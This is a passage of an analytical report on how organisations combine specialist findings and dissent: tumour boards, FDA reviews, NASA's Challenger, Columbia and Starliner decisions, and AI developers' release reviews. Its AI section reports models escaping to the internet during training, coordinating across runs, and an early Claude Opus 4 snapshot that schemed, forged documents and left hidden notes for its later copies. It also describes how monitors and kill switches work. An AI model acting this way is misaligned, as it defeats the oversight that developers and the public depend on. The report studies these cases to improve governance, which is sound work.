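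Doctors do not always carry out the team's recommendation. They could not implement between 1 and 16 percent of recommendations, according to Lamb and colleagues. Blazeby, Wilson and colleagues (2006), in *Analysis of clinical decision-making in multi-disciplinary cancer teams*, traced 273 decisions about cancers of the upper digestive tract. In 41 cases, or 15 percent, the patient received a different treatment from the one the team had recommended. In 18 cases the patient had another illness that made the plan unsuitable, in 14 the patient chose something else, and in 8, new clinical information arrived.

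Often someone, such as a nurse who had talked with the patient, could have known before the meeting that he was too frail for surgery or did not want it. Lamb and colleagues found that doctors made the decisions, mostly on clinical information, that nurses played little active part, and that patients' preferences seldom came up. As in the hidden profile experiments, the group overlooked information that only one member was likely to have.

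### Do patients live longer?

Observational studies disagree about whether multidisciplinary teams improve survival. In *Effects of multidisciplinary team working on breast cancer survival*, Kesson, Allardice and colleagues (2012) studied 13,722 women in the west of Scotland. Before one area introduced multidisciplinary teams in 1995, its breast cancer death rate was 11 percent higher than in neighbouring areas. Afterwards it was 18 percent lower. The comparison with neighbouring areas helps rule out region-wide improvements as the explanation. But the new teams also brought specialist surgeons and common guidelines, so the meetings may account for only part of the gain.

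*Tumor Boards and the Quality of Cancer Care* (Keating, Landrum and colleagues, 2013) compared 138 American hospitals for military veterans on 27 measures, including recommended treatments and survival. After the researchers corrected for making so many comparisons, tumour boards were associated with only one measure. The study recorded whether a hospital had a board and of what type, but not whether the board had discussed a particular patient's case or how good the discussion was, so effective and poor boards would have counted the same.

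There is very little randomised evidence on multidisciplinary teams. *Systematic review of multidisciplinary teams in the management of lung cancer* (Coory, Gkolia and colleagues, 2008) found better evidence that teams changed treatment than that they lengthened lives. The few studies that reported longer survival compared patients before and after a team started work, when other care may also have improved. A British pilot trial randomly assigned 88 patients with suspected lung cancer, but it tested a faster, centralised route to treatment rather than the team alone, and it was too small to show whether patients lived longer. Multidisciplinary meetings are now so common that few hospitals would agree to a trial in which half the patients went without one.

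Cancer conferences therefore give good evidence that a discussion between specialists can change a plan, and weak evidence that the new plan is better.

### A drug review modelled on a cancer conference

In June 2025 the FDA announced a national priority voucher for companies whose products serve national health interests. Voucher holders can expect a decision in one to two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. They must send their manufacturing data and draft label at least 60 days before the rest of the application. Reviewers from several disciplines study the evidence in advance and then meet for a single day, in a format the FDA compares to a tumour board. The FDA may take longer if an application is incomplete or its main trial has an ambiguous result.

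One promising part of this design is that the reviewers read the material before they meet, so they can spend the day on how their findings fit together. A long review does not guarantee that teams will pool their findings. In the aducanumab review, FDA had almost two years from the first joint meeting with Biogen and still kept its statisticians out of much of the discussion.

The comparison with a tumour board has limits. A board recommends treatment for one patient, and the doctor can change it the next week if a scan looks worse. A drug approval may affect millions of people, and the FDA can take years to reverse it. The evidence from hospitals also does not show that a day's discussion can replace months of checking. In the invented liver case, the toxicologist has to find the damage and the kidney specialist has to calculate the blood levels before anyone can connect the two findings.

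A short timetable also leaves little room for appeals. FDA allows up to 5 working days to accept a direct appeal to the head of the drug centre, 5 to appoint a panel, 35 to hear its advice and 5 to decide. An appeal that takes all of that time lasts 50 working days, or ten weeks, which is longer than the whole promised review. The head of the centre can shorten the panel's time or let the review run past its deadline, but a reviewer would have to ask for that while everyone else was trying to finish the review.

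The first approval under the scheme came in December 2025, for a version of the antibiotic Augmentin. Doctors had prescribed the drug for decades, and the approval was meant to strengthen US production, so we can learn little from it about how the method would handle two conflicting trials of a new drug. The Associated Press reported that current and former FDA staff were alarmed, and that people at the top of the agency were unsure which officials had the legal authority to sign. Career scientists and their supervisors normally make these decisions. If reviewers do not know who will decide, they cannot be sure whom to persuade or where to appeal.

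### How to tell pooling from a reading of reports

An observer at a release meeting could tell fairly quickly whether the participants were pooling risk signals. If they are only reading out reports, each team presents its result, answers a question or two, and gives way to the next. Everyone may be well informed by the end, but they would still have three acceptable liver results that no one had considered together.

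Reviewers pool their findings by asking questions that span several reports, such as whether the patients with abnormal liver tests also had poor kidney function. They can do this only if each team has brought its evidence as well as its verdict, and has had time to read the other teams' findings. The meeting needs a chair who won't settle for six separate approvals or a vote, and who can send a team away to check something. Reviewers who object stay in the discussion until the group knows what the disagreement depends on. If the decision-maker then changes the question, as FDA did with amyloid, the same reviewers get to answer the new one.

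An organisation can test whether its meetings change reviewers' recommendations, as cancer researchers do, by asking each reviewer to write down a recommendation beforehand and comparing it with what they recommend afterwards and why. If no recommendation changes in a year of meetings, circulating the reports by email would probably have been enough.

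## How do launch reviews handle dissent?

The FDA can withdraw a drug, even if that takes years, but NASA cannot recall a rocket after liftoff. NASA therefore holds a flight readiness review before each launch, in which it asks everyone responsible for part of the vehicle to certify that it is ready. The agency still lost two space shuttle crews, and in both cases engineers had worried beforehand about the fault that caused the loss.

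### Who certifies what

Shuttle launch reviews began at the lowest level, Level IV, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986).

| Level | Who | Task |
|---|---|---|
| IV | Contractors | Certify in writing that the parts they supply are ready |
| III | NASA project managers, each in charge of one element such as the boosters | Check the contractors' certificates and endorse their own element |
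| II | The shuttle programme manager | Receives the endorsements for every element |
| I | NASA's associate administrator for space flight | Chairs the final review, about two weeks before launch |

A mission management team took charge 48 hours before launch. It met the day before launch to close any open work and discuss new problems, and officials encouraged people to report concerns up to launch.

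NASA could fly the shuttle with known problems if managers waived the rule that prohibited it. NASA rated a part "Criticality 1" if it had no backup and its failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA required backups for most systems, so these parts needed a waiver. Managers could also impose a launch constraint, which barred further flights until someone resolved the problem or waived the constraint.

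NASA granted two kinds of waiver for the joints in the shuttle's boosters. Its top two management levels approved the first in March 1983. After worse damage in 1985, Lawrence Mulloy, the Level III manager for the boosters, imposed a launch constraint and then waived it for six flights in a row. Jesse Moore at Level I and Arnold Aldrich at Level II did not know about the constraint or its waivers when they reviewed Challenger's flight in January 1986. The certificates for Challenger's boosters did not mention the joint problem.

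### What did the engineers know about cold?

Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each booster joint against hot gas. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster maker, Morton Thiokol, feared that cold rubber would move into place too slowly. He compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. In July 1985 he had warned in a memo, reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, that the company was in danger of losing a flight.

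His best evidence came from a launch in January 1985, when the joints were at 53 °F (12 °C), the coldest so far. Gas had blown past the first seal in two of these joints and left jet-black grease behind. But the night before Challenger's launch, somebody pointed out that gas had also passed a seal on a flight at 75 °F, so temperature seemed to make little difference.

That comparison left out the flights with no damage. The Rogers Commission lists every flight, which allows a fairer test. The table below counts damage to the field joints, the type that failed on Challenger, and leaves out one flight whose boosters sank.

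| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with gas or heat damage to a field joint seal |
|---|---|---|
| Below 65 °F | 4 | 4 |
| 65 °F or above | 19 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is 7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20, or about 0.4 percent. Another possible cause is a change NASA made in 1984, when it began testing the joints for leaks at a higher pressure, which probably blew holes in the protective putty. All four cold flights came after that change. But among the 15 flights after it, the seals suffered damage on all four cold flights and only two of the 11 warm ones, so cold still looks important. The most recent cold flight launched only two weeks before Challenger, and its results may not have reached everyone.

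Challenger's joints would be at about 31 °F (−1 °C), far outside this experience.

### The night before Challenger

Thiokol's engineers first raised concerns about the cold with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, at 5:45 p.m. on 27 January. Judson Lovingood, Marshall's deputy shuttle manager, understood them to be recommending a delay, but his superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought they had only raised questions that needed looking into. Lovingood suggested alerting Aldrich at Level II, but Reinartz decided against it.

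A longer teleconference began at 8:45 p.m. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching below 53 °F. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a flight, after 24 successful launches without it, and that NASA might have to wait until April for warm enough weather.

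Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers reversed the recommendation without asking the engineers for their views again. When the call resumed, Reinartz asked whether anybody disagreed, and nobody spoke.

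Lund later explained that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. That evening the company had tried to prove that they would fail, but could not. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that such a proof was impossible, because five of the joints did not fail. An engineer who predicted that all of them would fail would have been wrong, even though one failure was enough to destroy the shuttle.

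Little of the objection then reached senior managers. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay, and NASA staff told him they would pass on his concerns as advice. Shortly before midnight, Mulloy and Reinartz called Aldrich about the ships waiting to recover the boosters, but did not mention the seals. Mulloy considered the matter resolved at his level. At 5 a.m. Marshall's director heard that some people at Thiokol had been worried about the cold and that everyone now agreed to launch. Moore, Aldrich, the launch director and the director of the launch site all told the Commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

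Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

Hardy promised beforehand not to launch against Thiokol's advice, so Challenger would almost certainly have stayed on the ground that morning if Thiokol had kept to its first recommendation. The launch director also said he would have stopped the launch if he had known, but this is weaker evidence because he said it after the accident, when it would have been hard to say anything else.

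### Habit or haste?

In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, which Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that engineers and managers had gradually come to see damaged seals as normal. She called this process the normalisation of deviance. Most of these engineers and managers followed NASA's rules, and each decision to accept some damage seemed reasonable because it built on the previous one.

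The history of the seals fits her account well. NASA and Thiokol had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. On the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, it burned 0.053 inches into one. Thiokol later calculated that such damage could reach at most 0.090 inches, and found that a seal with 0.095 inches missing still held in a laboratory test. Managers used these results to justify further flights. The booster project then stopped classifying the erosion as an anomaly. NASA required projects to report every anomaly to Aldrich's office, so this change removed one way he could have learnt about the problem.

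The rival explanation is that NASA was in a hurry. It had flown nine missions in 1985 and hoped to fly 24 a year by 1990, a pace the Rogers Commission criticised. An official signed the 1983 waiver less than a week before a launch. He denied that the waiver was connected to the launch, but two other officials said it was meant to let that flight go ahead. The Commission also concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their recommendation to accommodate a major customer, but Mason said the remarks from Marshall had made little difference to him.

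Earlier on 27 January, the mission management team had called off that day's launch because of strong crosswinds. Its members were willing to lose a day, which is hard to explain by haste alone. They had a rule about wind but none about the temperature of the joints. Vaughan's account best explains why there was still no temperature rule after years of joint damage. Pressure from a customer better explains why Thiokol's managers gave way that evening, when their own engineers had not changed their minds.

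### Columbia: three requests for a photograph

On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers noticed the strike on film the next morning, according to Spaceflight Now's *Decision-making during the flight*, which reproduces part of the accident report. The film did not show how badly the foam had damaged the wing, so they wanted the Defense Department to photograph the shuttle in orbit.

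The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which published its report that August, traced three separate requests.

| Who asked | Whom they asked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bob Page, head of the group that studied launch film, on 17 January | Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager | Hale contacted a defence official on 22 January, and the military began to look into it |
| Bob White, a manager at a shuttle contractor, on 21 January | Lambert Austin, a shuttle manager in Houston | Austin telephoned a defence office to ask what it would take |
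| Rodney Rocha, an engineer who helped to lead the team assessing the damage, on 21 January | His own engineering management, by email | He heard back that the shuttle's managers were not asking for outside images |

Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, learnt on 22 January that people were asking the military for images. She tried to find out who needed them by asking other managers, but not the team assessing the damage. Nobody she spoke to claimed the request, so she had it stopped. Rocha had gone through his engineering managers instead of the mission's chain of command, which made his request harder to trace. He drafted an email calling the refusal wrong and bordering on irresponsible, but did not send it because he did not want to bypass his managers.

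The engineers had to show that they needed images of the damage to Columbia, but without them they could not show how serious the damage was. As the Columbia Accident Investigation Board pointed out, they had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have required proof that it was safe. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same reversed burden of proof before the Challenger launch 17 years earlier, though they could speak directly to the managers who could delay it.

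Foam loss had also become familiar. It happened on almost every flight, and NASA did not fully understand why, according to Spaceflight Now's *Findings*, a compilation of the Board's conclusions. When a large piece broke off the same part of the tank three months earlier, managers did not class it as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required them to resolve the problem before flying again. They were also under intense pressure to deliver a section of the International Space Station by a fixed date.

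Ham also doubted that anyone could repair the wing in orbit, which gave her another reason to see little value in photographs, since they would not change what NASA did. But she had not asked for a serious study of the options. Hal Gehman, the Board's chairman, told Congress during the investigation that nobody knew whether images would have changed the outcome, according to Furniss. But the Board's final report considered a rescue by another shuttle, Atlantis, difficult but feasible if NASA had recognised the damage early in the flight. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

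### An authority outside the project

After the Columbia accident, the investigation board recommended an independent engineering authority that would control technical requirements and all waivers of them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under this arrangement, Mulloy could not have waived the launch constraint he had imposed himself, as he did six times before the Challenger accident.

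*Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) describes how NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center handles dissent. NASA has three technical authorities, for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health. Their staff work alongside a project but report through a separate chain that leads to NASA's administrator. An engineer who disagrees with the project manager can therefore appeal to somebody whose budget does not depend on the project. NASA first planned to rely on individual experts authorised to approve technical matters, but moved to a system closer to the one Goddard already used.

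These authorities also handle formal dissent, which NASA called "dissenting opinions" until August 2020 (NASA, 2023). An employee can use the process when a decision seems contrary to the agency's interests and important enough for higher management to review. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* adds that the objection must have a sound rationale and that the person must ask for it to be recorded. Someone who would have chosen differently but can accept the decision does not qualify.

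At NASA, the two sides first agree on what they disagree about. Each then sets out its view of the risks, and a manager decides. A dissenter who still objects can take the case up level by level, as far as the administrator. The technical authority must make sure the outcome is recorded, and NASA forbids retribution. Having both sides set out their view of the risks would have helped the two OpenAI employees who wrote to executives about monitoring, because the reported reply dealt with the schedule and not the risk.

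Dissenters must bring a well-supported argument based on data, a requirement that could exclude the people who most need the process. Boisjoly could probably have met it with his photographs of blackened joints, although he could not quantify the danger. Rocha would have struggled, because he was asking for the data. NASA could treat a request for evidence as a valid form of dissent, with a lower standard of proof than a request to stop a flight.

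Outsiders cannot easily tell how often dissent channels change a decision. *Stifling Dissent*, a report by the American watchdog group POGO, found few public success stories from the channels at federal agencies. Some successes may go unseen, since a problem that engineers fix before launch seldom makes the news. The report distinguishes channels that only inform leaders of a disagreement from those that must investigate and settle it. NASA's channel is the second, stronger kind.

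### Did the remedies work for Starliner?

Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the space station in June 2024. Five thrusters failed as it approached, and for a time it could not move forward. The crew docked after four of the thrusters recovered. The test flight was planned for 8 to 14 days, but the capsule stayed for 93 days while engineers studied the problem. NASA brought it back empty in September, and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX vehicle the following March.

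NASA completed an investigation in November 2025 and published the 312-page report, with redactions, on 19 February 2026. The investigators interviewed 66 people. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) quotes the report at length. Much of the report would have been familiar to the shuttle accident investigators.

Thrusters had already failed on both of Starliner's earlier, uncrewed flights. Tests before the first flight had shown that the thrusters might exceed their approved temperature limits. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the heat problem. According to Jared Isaacman, who became NASA's administrator after the crewed flight, earlier investigations had often stopped before finding the direct cause, or had accepted a failure as unexplained. NASA had had technical authorities for well over a decade by the time of the crewed flight, but they had not prevented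 the agency from growing used to a fault.

Once the capsule was in orbit, some staff again felt they had to prove it unsafe. Interviewees saw some managers at NASA and Boeing as overly optimistic, and one compared opposing them to "pushing a rock uphill". Others described yelling in meetings. The meetings had no published agenda, so people went to every one in case it decided how the crew would return. NASA now says it let its desire to have two companies able to fly astronauts influence engineering and operational decisions, especially during and just after the mission.

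Formal dissent was of limited help during those weeks because it is mainly a way to appeal a decision, and NASA had not yet made one. Before a decision, technical authorities are supposed to seek out people who disagree and help resolve the dispute. The interviews suggest this did not go well. It was also unclear who had the authority to decide. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on NASA's safety advisory panel, said declaring a mishap soon after docking would have made this much clearer.

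Even so, the people with doubts prevailed, unlike in 1986 and 2003. Independent authorities may have helped, but the choice was also easier. NASA had time to test thrusters on the ground and another spacecraft to bring the astronauts home. If the doubts about Starliner proved wrong, NASA would lose months and be embarrassed, whereas Columbia's managers believed they had no other way to get the crew back.

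The empty capsule's safe landing does not prove that the decision was a false alarm. A thruster in the crew module failed on the way down, leaving only one that could control movement around one axis. Investigators said that losing that one too would have killed anyone on board. NASA has since classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, and the report makes 61 recommendations for the next crewed flight, according to Michigan Public (2026).

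### A veto or a recorded dissent?

Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster contractor Morton Thiokol, could have stopped the Challenger launch if he had held a veto. NASA could not give every engineer a veto, since even ten independent vetoes would block most sound launches. The complaint by Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, about waiting until April was also fair in general, because an objector who only has to say no doesn't have to consider the harm a delay would do.

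A veto also puts pressure on whoever holds it. Hardy had said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice, so in practice the company had a veto that night. Marshall's managers questioned its recommendation at length, and the four Thiokol managers gave up the veto within half an hour. Their company depended on NASA's business, so somebody with no stake in the contract could have refused more easily.

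With recorded dissent, the person in charge keeps the final decision but has to make it knowing that others object. If a rule had required Thiokol to attach its engineers' objections to the final recommendation and send both to Moore, he could still have launched Challenger, but he would have known that the engineers wanted to wait and could have asked them why. The rule would have added very little work. However, a determined manager can read an objection, write a polite answer and carry on. The threat of a formal dissent can also delay a project almost as a veto would, and Hyde and colleagues list this among the signs of an unhealthy dispute.

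An organisation could record a dissent and pause the launch until somebody outside the project has answered it in writing, by a set deadline. The objector would get a hearing without having to win the argument, and a weak objection would delay the launch by hours or days instead of months. The deadline would have to be very short in an emergency in orbit.

A limit agreed in advance can stop a launch without anyone having to argue for it. Crosswinds stopped Challenger's launch on 27 January without a two-hour argument because NASA had already agreed what to do about wind. If it had also set a minimum temperature for the joints after the joint damage at 53 °F a year earlier, Boisjoly would not have had to persuade anyone that evening. But written limits work only for dangers that people have already thought about. NASA had no rule requiring photographs after a foam strike, so Rocha would still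 have needed a good reason to send his email.

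## How do AI developers combine findings today?

AI developers' release reviews are newer and less detailed than NASA's launch reviews. The companies write most of their own rules, and outsiders know those rules mainly from what the companies publish. METR lists twelve developers with a published safety policy for frontier models. OpenAI's published account is the longest and the least settled, because the company has changed its procedures several times since July.

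### OpenAI's reviews and safety cases

OpenAI described its newest arrangement on 18 November 2026. In the safety review before each new stage, staff examine both the model and its safeguards. The company says they judge whether all the protections together are enough for what the model can do and access. No single team can make that judgement because, for example, security engineers know how strong the sandbox is, while alignment researchers know how often the model tries to leave it.

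The announcement is less clear about who makes the final decision. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Because OpenAI says only "may", outsiders can't tell which decisions reach these groups.

OpenAI has also begun to use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company's September guidelines base the argument on alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes OpenAI calling safety cases "an aspirational north star" and notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. Six weeks later, the company required an approved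 safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, according to Raj (2026) in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Raj does not report who approves them or whether anyone has rejected one.

A safety case can make teams connect their findings, because each part of the argument depends on the others. For example, one of OpenAI's guidelines advises developers to hide a model's written reasoning from the automated graders that assign rewards. Monitors read that reasoning to catch bad behaviour. If the graders also see it, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well, and the monitors would lose their evidence. A team working only on better grading would have little reason to think of this precaution.

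### Who recommends and who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out a clearer order for public releases. The Safety Advisory Group, which knows the most about the evidence, makes recommendations to the company's leadership, and the board committee oversees the result. An appendix gives the chief executive, or someone he designates, the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk.

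The board committee has slowed releases at least twice. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, quotes court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee had often asked for more data before a final review. The campaign also says the committee can halt a release. The Safety Advisory Group has no power that strong, but the directors can only use theirs on problems that somebody brings to them.

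The advisory group's leadership changes every year. In April 2025 Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that OpenAI had put all its safety governance under the group, which Sandhini Agarwal then chaired. It also reported that OpenAI had spread the work of preparing for severe risks over several teams. A spokesperson said the rotation balanced continuity with fresh perspectives. A new chair may well question a label that an earlier one accepted, but has to learn each open case from the files, as every new worker did in Southport.

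OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, gives the fullest account of how the company weighs evidence. Evaluators first run automated tests with preset thresholds. A model that reaches a threshold may have reached a new tier of risk. Evaluators then consider expert red teaming, outside advice and slower, more expensive tests. The final determination is "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which includes how sound the tests were.

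A formula for combining findings would probably give false precision, because nobody knows the likelihood ratios. But with a holistic judgement, an outsider cannot check whether two moderate findings counted for more together than either did alone.

Two of the framework's rules favour caution. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's ability, because users may later find better ways to get results from it. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. A worried evaluator therefore needs only a reasonable doubt, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the boosters would fail. However, the second rule applies only to what a model can do, and whether the safeguards are good enough remains a matter of judgement. For safeguards, the framework requires only "appropriate safety margins".

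When OpenAI accepts a risk, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold. With a good list, a later team could see which new finding should reopen the case. Every six months, the company also decides whether its most capable models that fall under EU law need an updated report, but it can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. OpenAI released or planned an Astra model in September, October and November, so the exception could apply often.

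Some faults have no obvious place in either framework. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and its main example of severe harm is an incident that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Its manipulation category mostly concerns influence campaigns, for which the company relies on monitoring after release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved persuasion out of that framework altogether. A model that flatters its users, as GPT-4o did, fits none of these categories, so OpenAI has to rely on the promise it made after that release to address the fault.

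### Escalation after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the breach primarily as a security issue, and only later as the work of models that resort to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. General Motors also miscategorised a problem with its ignition switch, and in both cases the category influenced which experts investigated.

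In its August technical report, OpenAI acknowledged that misaligned behaviour may not fit the usual categories and can require specialists in alignment, safety, security and late-stage training. The company promised to add a protocol for such behaviour to its existing incident plan, but most of the protocol was not yet in place when the report appeared.

| Planned change | Weakness in the summer of 2026 | What the plan leaves open |
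|---|---|---|
| Levels of severity with set triggers, such as attempts to get round a boundary or coordination between separate runs | On-call staff had to judge the message board for themselves | Whether several mild signs can add up to a severe one |
| One procedure for alerts from monitors and from employees | Responders knew about the board and their leaders did not | Whether an employee who raises a concern gets an answer |
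| A list of the teams that must join each response | OpenAI treated the problem mainly as one of security | Which person follows the case until it closes |
| Clear decision rights, including who approves a restart | OpenAI has not named who let the tests resume on 7 July | Who will hold each right |

The third row matters most for ownership. OpenAI calls it "cross-functional response ownership", but a list of teams is similar to what the Southport agencies had. If the finished protocol names teams but no individual, each team may again expect another to follow up.

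The 30-minute rule for serious alerts was further along, since OpenAI said on 18 August that it was part of its current system. The company also aims to raise each alert within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something worrying, so a run could continue for about an hour before staff had to pause it. A major strength of the rule is that staff must pause a run when they are uncertain about it.

Staff had a chance to apply it on 20 September, when a model in training reached the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a person began reviewing the monitor's alert within three minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. If this alert had the highest priority, as an escape to the internet surely should, staff overran the limit by roughly two hours. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill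 Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that, according to OpenAI, staff had expected an automatic stop and were unsure whether to end the run themselves when none came. They may have taken the lack of an automatic stop as a sign that the problem was less serious.

In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that cuts a research job off from its model within 35 seconds of an order to stop. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that someone or something must still decide to give the order, and that OpenAI has not published how often it has used the service or how many stops were false alarms.

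The monitors that raise these alerts also combine some signals themselves. Simple detectors watch the model's internal activity, other models review its reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can read a whole transcript before deciding whether a person should look. An investigator can connect ten small oddities that would each go unnoticed alone. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. But an investigator that reads one transcript at a time could miss the pattern when agents share discoveries across many runs, as they did in July. The planned trigger for coordination between runs will work only if something compares the runs.

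### How OpenAI judged Astra's hacking ability

OpenAI combined test scores with expert judgement in its decision about GPT-6 Astra. Under its framework, a model has Critical hacking ability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given a general goal. On 7 August 2026 the company concluded that Astra might have reached this level, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra was the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence.

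| Evidence | Result | Limit of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, a test of attacks that use known flaws | Astra scored 100 percent | It may have met the flaws during training |
| A new version with 20 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs | Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws | All 20 flaws are in one piece of software |
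| Expert-led attack on a well-protected browser | Astra escaped the browser and ran commands on the computer | One target |
| Expert-led attack on a well-protected operating system | Astra went from an ordinary user's rights to full control | One target |

The perfect score is probably the weakest evidence, because a model that had memorised the answers could also have got it. OpenAI recognised this and built the second test. The expert assessments come closest to the wording of the threshold, but the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and the published examples cover very few. No score could show how far success on those targets would carry over to others, so somebody had to judge that.

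OpenAI acted before this judgement was made. From 7 August, it required monitoring whenever anyone used Astra with tools, and it applied its strictest security to work on the model. This follows from the threshold formula, because extra monitoring is less burdensome than cancelling a model and so is justified at a much lower probability of danger.

The company then relied on its own tests to decide whether Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards have to catch the remaining 8.5 percent. In tests where the models could cheat by attacking nearby systems, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56 percent of the time and Astra never did.

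Finding no misbehaviour is stronger evidence when more tests were run. If a model misbehaves in none of n independent tests, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval), which is 10 percent after 30 tests and 1 percent after 300. The result is also weak evidence if the model recognised that it was being tested. Astra did worse in the UK AI Security Institute's later simulation, which suggests that its good result did not hold in every setting.

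### Anthropic and the advice on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing more capable models, relies on Risk Reports, which set out how much risk remains given all the evidence and safeguards together. For a pilot report on sabotage by AI models, published in October 2025, the company's alignment researchers wrote the argument, its internal Alignment Stress-Testing team criticised it, and METR reviewed it from outside. METR agreed that the overall risk was very low but disputed parts of the reasoning. Anthropic published both reviews with the report, so readers can see where people disagreed.

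Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, since replaced, gave the final decision on safeguards to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. They had to seek comments from inside and outside the company and inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. Employees could report breaches of the policy anonymously.

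That version was in force when Apollo Research, an outside tester, advised Anthropic not to deploy an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, either publicly or internally. Apollo gave this advice because the snapshot schemed and deceived so often when deception was useful. In some tests it tried to write self-spreading programs, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

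Anthropic included the advice in the system card, the safety document it published with the finished model in May 2025. It replied that its staff had seen similar behaviour in early snapshots of the model, that these versions obeyed harmful instructions too readily, and that later training had largely fixed the problem. It released the later version.

This was a good way to treat a dissent. Anthropic published both the objection and its reason for going ahead. It also did what Apollo had asked, but only in the sense that it released a different version from the one Apollo had tested. The weak point is the evidence for the repair, because Apollo had tested only the snapshot and readers had to rely on Anthropic's own tests to believe that the final model did not have the same fault. Anthropic could have strengthened its reply by having Apollo repeat the worst tests on the final version before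 launch.

### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind uses councils. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* sets critical capability levels, at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards, and evaluators look for early warnings that a model is approaching one. Version 2.0, from February 2025, sent the plan for responding to a warning to "appropriate corporate governance bodies", such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. It joined these examples with "and/or", so it is unclear which council would decide if two disagreed.

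Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, added an explicit decision on whether a risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind also said it would review a safety case before launching any model that reached a relevant capability level, and before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The review before internal use is useful because a model can do harm inside a company long before the public sees it.

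The table compares the three companies' published arrangements. Nearly everything in it is the companies' own account.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who collects findings | Safety Advisory Group | The authors of each Risk Report | Evaluators, who report to the councils |
| Who challenges them | The same group, the board committee and outside assessors | Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR, in the 2025 pilot | The councils |
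| Who decides | Chief executive or someone he designates | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under version 2.2 | One or more councils |
| Is dissent recorded? | The *Frontier Governance Framework* has no rule for it | Anthropic published critical reviews in the pilot and Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4 | The framework has no rule for it |
| What the company publishes | Frameworks, system cards and some incident reports | Policy, system cards and Risk Reports | Framework, model cards and some safety reports |

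Of the arrangements described here, only Anthropic's pilot required one group to write the whole argument and a separate group to attack it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group both assembles the case and judges it. This saves time, but a group that has spent weeks assembling evidence may struggle to see what is missing.

### What does the law require?

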